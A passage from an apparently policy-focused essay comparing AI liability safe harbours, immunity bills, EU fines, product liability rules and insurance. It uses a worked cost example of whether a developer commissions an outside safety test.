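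Immunity is worth more where courts often make even careful companies pay. If a developer that had commissioned the test still faced a 50% chance of liability after an attack, immunity would save it £4m.

American legislatures have passed or debated several kinds of protection.

| Law or bill | What the company must do | What it gains | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio's data protection law | Keep to a security programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework | A defence to certain claims over data breaches | In force since 2018 |
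| Texas's AI governance law | Substantially follow a recognised AI risk framework and find the violation through its own review | A defence against state enforcement | In force since January 2026 |
| California's SB 813 | Commission a voluntary audit that meets a recognised standard | Evidence it can use in court, but no immunity | Signed in September 2026, takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 3444 | Publish a safety protocol, keep to it and publish a report on each model | Immunity for the largest harms, unless intentional or reckless | Back in a Senate committee since May 2026 |
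| Federal RISE Act | Publish details of the model and its limitations | Immunity for errors when licensed professionals use the product | In committee |

The Ohio Revised Code's *Chapter 1354* gives a company a defence if it creates, maintains and complies with a written cybersecurity programme that "reasonably conforms" to an industry-recognised framework, such as one from NIST. LexisNexis' *Ohio law provides legal safe harbor for compliant cybersecurity programs* explains that the defence covers tort claims that a failure to take reasonable security measures caused a data breach. The company must follow its programme as well as write it, which is more than a duty to consider a framework would require. When a framework's publisher revises it, companies have a year to conform to the new version, so they cannot rely on an outdated standard for long.

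A company cannot be sure in advance that it qualifies for Ohio's safe harbor. Vorys' *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation* warned that many of the frameworks, including NIST's, have no standard certification process, so conformity may be hard to prove. A company may end up arguing about whether its programme "reasonably" conformed instead of whether its security was reasonable. AI safety codes would raise the same difficulty, especially where they recommend "appropriate" measures. No study appears to have measured whether Ohio companies improved their security because of the law.

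The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act applies the idea to AI and rewards companies for looking for problems. A company has a defence if it discovered its own violation through testing. It also has one if it discovered the violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's risk management profile for generative AI or another recognised framework.

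However, private companies face little liability under the Texas law even without the defence. The law mainly bans building or deploying AI with the intention of causing certain harms, such as encouraging people to commit crimes. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and a company has 60 days to correct a violation before the state can sue. The developer that skipped the outside test was careless at worst, so it would not need the defence. In the formula, q₀ is close to zero, so protection from that liability is worth almost nothing.

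### How California's shield disappeared

SB 813 would originally have shielded AI companies almost entirely from liability, but it became law in 2026 without that protection. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the March 2025 version, under which the Attorney General would have approved private organisations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, its certificate would have been a complete defence, except against a claim of intentional misconduct.

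Senator Jerry McNerney, who introduced the bill, wanted independent experts to set standards that could adapt as the technology changed. A group of academics and civil society experts agreed that AI develops too fast for traditional agencies. Lawmakers give much the same reason for a duty to consider, but McNerney offered companies a large reward for following the standards.

The committee's analysis strongly criticised that reward. In its example, a company put certified software in its self-driving cars, noticed serious safety problems and kept the cars on the road. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue either the company or the software's developer. Companies would also have a reason not to investigate dangers, because knowing about a danger could make the harm look intentional. Certifiers that competed for customers might lower their standards. Fathom, the organisation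 that sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier itself.

Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents lawyers who sue companies, thought the shield unnecessary because a company that followed a certifier's good standards could already argue in court that it had taken care. The group also thought that the shield would leave injured people with nothing if the standards were poor.

More surprisingly, technology trade associations opposed the bill even though their members stood to gain the immunity. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill used vague terms such as "heightened care" and excluded industry from the certifying organisations. TechNet preferred established international standards. The associations may have opposed the bill because AI companies expected few successful lawsuits and so placed little value on immunity, or because the associations distrusted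 the certifiers.

In April 2025 McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care. A victim could have overcome it with any "admissible evidence the court finds is contrary to the presumption". The rule for British workplace codes is the reverse, since a company that departs from the code bears the burden of proof.

The presumption disappeared too. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), prepared for a July 2026 hearing, describes a bill about standards for auditors and lists no protection from lawsuits. Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that met a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a claim that an AI model caused harm. A company is not liable solely because it failed to meet a standard, and nobody has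 to commission an audit.

This rule is close to the one for the Highway Code and to what the Consumer Attorneys had described as existing law. It gives a developer some reason to pay for an outside audit, because a jury may hear about the audit. The benefit will take time to arrive. The law takes effect on 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* from Senator McNerney's office, but the state has until January 2028 to publish its criteria for approving auditors.

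### Immunity in return for publishing documents

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) would protect developers from liability for "critical harms". These are harms that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people, or cause at least $1 billion of property damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or certain conduct by an AI model acting on its own. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release and publish a report on its risk assessments. It would lose the protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

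Oddly, the threshold means that a developer might have to compensate the victims of an attack that injured 99 people, but not those of one that injured 100.

OpenAI backed the bill in the spring. In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, Munis (2026) reported that the company thought this approach would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill, and its head of state government relations called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities does not usually depend on a company's state of mind. Gabriel Weil of Touro University found the approach "pretty indefensible", because developers would get near-total protection in return for a very weak requirement.

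The bill's wording supports Weil's criticism. The protocol must cover "whether and how" the developer will use third parties to assess risks, so a developer could write that it will not use them. The developer in the running example could then skip the outside test, release the model and remain immune unless a court found it reckless, which its one-line note might help to prove.

If a company is immune whether or not it commissions a test, both q₀ and q₁ in the formula are zero, and so is the saving from testing. Immunity encourages the conduct that the law requires in return, but it removes the financial reason for every other safeguard. Immunity that depended on the outside test would give a developer some reason to commission it, whereas immunity that depends on publishing a document mostly encourages publication.

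Under SB 3444, a developer with a similar protocol would also count as having met the conditions if it agreed "to be bound by" the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which covers codes of practice. Several leading developers have already signed the EU code. On a literal reading, a developer would only have to agree to the requirements, because the clause does not mention complying with them. A court might interpret it more strictly, but legislators who want to reward companies for following a code should make the reward depend on whether they followed it.

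The bill has not advanced. The Senate sent it back to its Assignments committee on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). On 6 July the governor signed a different law, SB 315, which requires yearly audits of the largest AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026). That law gives injured people no new right to sue (Legal Examiner, *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm*).

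In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the RISE Act (a different measure from New York's RAISE Act) in June 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025) would protect developers when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses an AI product to serve a client and the product makes an error. To qualify, the developer would have to publish three things and keep them up to date:

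- a model card, which describes the model's training data, test results, limitations and safeguards
- a model specification, which includes the instructions that shape the model's behaviour
- guidance for professionals on the product's known failures and suitable uses.

The immunity would cover a good deal of ordinary carelessness, though not recklessness or wilful misconduct. The bill defines a false or misleading output as an "error" only if a reasonable developer could have foreseen that it would cause harm. Suppose a model gives a doctor the wrong dose of a drug, the doctor relies on it, and the developer should have foreseen the mistake. The developer would be immune if its documents were in order, and the patient could sue only the doctor.

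*Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, from Senator Lummis's office, argues that existing rules expose developers to legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, and that differences between the states discourage investment. The argument is reasonable when the professional is a doctor who can check a dose. Neither the argument nor the bill would apply to biological weapons, because an attacker is not a professional serving a client.

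Under the bill, a model card must be at least as rigorous as those of the developer's industry peers. This is useful for a safety code because the standard would rise if leading companies improved, though it could also fall if they all published less. PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the bill as still in committee, although it was supposed to take effect in December 2025.

Critics of AI immunity often point to Section 230, the 1996 American law that lets online platforms moderate content without becoming liable as its publisher. Carson (2026), in *Testimony of Brad R. Carson*, told a Senate committee that people now widely and rightly criticise that law for enabling harm, and asked whether Congress would repeat its mistakes with AI. Carson leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also criticised SB 53 as too weak. The comparison is fair in one respect, because immunity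 is hard to withdraw once an industry depends on it. A legislature could reduce that risk by giving any safe harbour an expiry date.

### Fines under the EU AI Act

If the provider of a general-purpose model intentionally or negligently breaks the EU AI Act, Article 101 lets the European Commission fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When setting the amount, the Commission must take into account any commitments the provider made in a code of practice.

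The duty to consider therefore falls on the regulator, much as British statutes place one on judges. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Act does not specify whether a commitment should make a fine larger or smaller. A company that kept its commitments but still broke the law could reasonably ask for leniency, and should expect more of it than a company that signed the code and then ignored it.

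A fine can also change the developer's calculation before anyone suffers harm. In the example, an attack happens only 1% of the time, but a regulator can discover a skipped test after any release. If skipping the test carried a 50% chance of a £20m fine, commissioning it would save the developer £10m in expected fines, which alone is more than the £9m cost.

Much larger fines can make the test worthwhile even when they are unlikely to be imposed. A company with a turnover of £20bn could face a fine of up to £600m under the EU's 3% limit. Under the weakest liability rule in the example, the developer needs another £7.4m of expected savings to justify the test. It would get them if the test reduced its chance of the maximum fine by about one and a quarter percentage points.

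California's penalties are too small to have this effect. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, less than a tenth of what the test costs in the example, so a developer would save money by skipping the test even if it were certain to be fined once.

The European fine is less certain than these numbers suggest, because a developer that departed from the code faces no fine if its own testing was adequate. By early December 2026 the Commission did not appear to have fined any provider of a general-purpose model. Until it does, companies will have to guess how likely a fine is and how much their commitments will count.

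### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defective products, whether or not they were careless, and expressly treats software as a product. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to private property or data. Companies cannot use the directive to claim for their own losses.

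A claimant still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- **Disclosure.** If the claimant has enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant documents, while protecting trade secrets.
- **Refusal to disclose.** If the manufacturer does not hand them over, the court must presume that the product was defective.
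- **Broken safety rules.** The court must also presume a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- **Technical complexity.** If the case is still excessively difficult to prove for scientific or technical reasons, the claimant may only have to show that a defect, or its causal link to the harm, is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut each presumption.

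In the running example, victims of an attack in Europe could use these rules to ask a court to order the developer to produce its test records and the note about skipping the outside test. Under a bare duty to consider, they would have no such right unless they had already started some other lawsuit. An attacker's involvement does not reduce a manufacturer's liability if a product defect also helped cause the harm.

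A voluntary safety code would not trigger the presumption about broken safety rules, because its recommendations are not mandatory. A claimant might argue that Article 55 of the AI Act is a mandatory safety requirement and use the code to show what complying with it involves, but no court has ruled on this argument. The code could matter more to a defence available in most member states, which lets a manufacturer escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. That is hard to prove if an official code recommended a test that would have found the defect.

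The directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product, so a developer could defend itself by arguing that an attacker misused information and that nothing was wrong with the software. Victims would reply that a model which readily helps people make weapons lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. Courts have not yet chosen between these arguments.

Under liability without fault, following the code is no longer a defence in itself, so the numbers in the formula change. If victims have the same chance of winning whether or not the developer commissioned the test, the saving from the test is £12m multiplied by that chance. The developer commissions the test only if victims would win more than 75% of the time, compared with 47% when following the code is a defence. The saving can never exceed the £12m of loss that the test prevents, so this kind of liability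 does not lead the developer to overspend on safeguards. Its weakness is that victims of a complicated AI accident may rarely have a 75% chance of winning, even with the new presumptions.

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, for fault-based claims. It would have covered losses outside the product rules, such as discrimination, and let courts presume that a company's fault had caused its AI system's harmful output. The Commission abandoned the directive in early 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Kierans and colleagues quote the directive's definition of a duty of care as "a required standard of conduct, set by national or Union law". A voluntary code would not have met that definition either, though it might have helped a judge decide what the legal standard required. Fault-based claims now depend on each member state's negligence rules,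 which differ.

### Losses too large for the company to pay

A company can't lose more than it has. If the developer could pay only £500m of the £2bn loss, the test would save it £3.9m instead of £15.6m under a reversed burden of proof, so it would skip the £9m test. Changing the rules of evidence further would not help, because the saving would be only £4.9m even if victims were certain to win whenever the developer had skipped the test. Under the reversed burden, the developer would need to be able to pay about £1.15bn for the test to be worthwhile.

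The largest technology companies could pay £2bn, but a younger developer with heavy debts might not be able to. That sum is also small compared with the damage from the disasters that safety codes are mainly meant to prevent. A pandemic could cost trillions, more than any developer could pay.

Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive. Suppose the law required the developer to insure the £1.5bn it could not pay. Under the reversed burden, a premium covering only expected claims would be £12m without the test and £0.3m with it. That £11.7m saving, added to the £3.9m the developer saves directly, would again make the test worth £15.6m. An insurer might also insist on the test before offering cover.

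This works only if the insurer can tell how risky a particular model is. Insurers price car insurance using millions of past claims, but they have no comparable record of AI-assisted attacks. An insurer that charged every developer the same premium would give none of them a reason to test, and some insurers might refuse to cover the risk.

Nuclear power shows how much damage insurance can cover. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators must carry private insurance and, after a serious accident, pay into a shared fund. Together these provide about $16 billion, and the law caps the industry's liability at roughly that amount. Kierans and colleagues note that the cap helps victims get paid quickly, but that the damage could exceed the compensation available. The Japanese government, for example, has estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion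 yen, well over $100 billion.

Kierans and colleagues suggest that a similar cap, combined with certification by a federal body, could encourage AI developers to adopt rigorous standards voluntarily. But under the formula, a cap of £500m weakens the developer's incentive exactly as much as being unable to pay more than £500m. Nuclear regulators make up for this by licensing and inspecting reactors. Without similar controls, a cap for AI developers would protect the companies better than the public. Kierans and colleagues also draw a stricter lesson from nuclear law, under which operators remain liable for harm by third parties if their own security was inadequate.

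A government may need the power to stop a release that poses the largest risks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for this power in a June 2026 essay that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length. He compared frontier models to aeroplanes and wanted qualified outsiders to test the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Under his proposal, the authorities could block or reverse the release of a model that failed to meet high safety standards. Such a rule would also bind Anthropic's competitors, unlike the company's abandoned promise to pause.

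A power like this avoids the difficulties with q and with the company's ability to pay, because the authorities do not have to wait for an attack, find the responsible model or collect damages. The developer in the running example could not save the cost of the test by accepting a small chance of a lawsuit, because it could not release the model without the test.

The regulator would still need a way to decide which models were safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends safety cases, which OpenAI later introduced for its own reviews. Reviewers assume that a system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. This resembles a reversed burden of proof, but applies before release instead of after an accident. Unlike under a safe harbour, a developer cannot satisfy the reviewers just by showing that it followed recommended practices. It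 has to explain why those practices make this particular model safe enough.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work, and that critics in other industries think safety cases can give false assurance. Companies and regulators would also have to build the expertise to review them. A regulator without it might approve dangerous models or delay safe ones, and a mistaken approval could help the developer in a later lawsuit.
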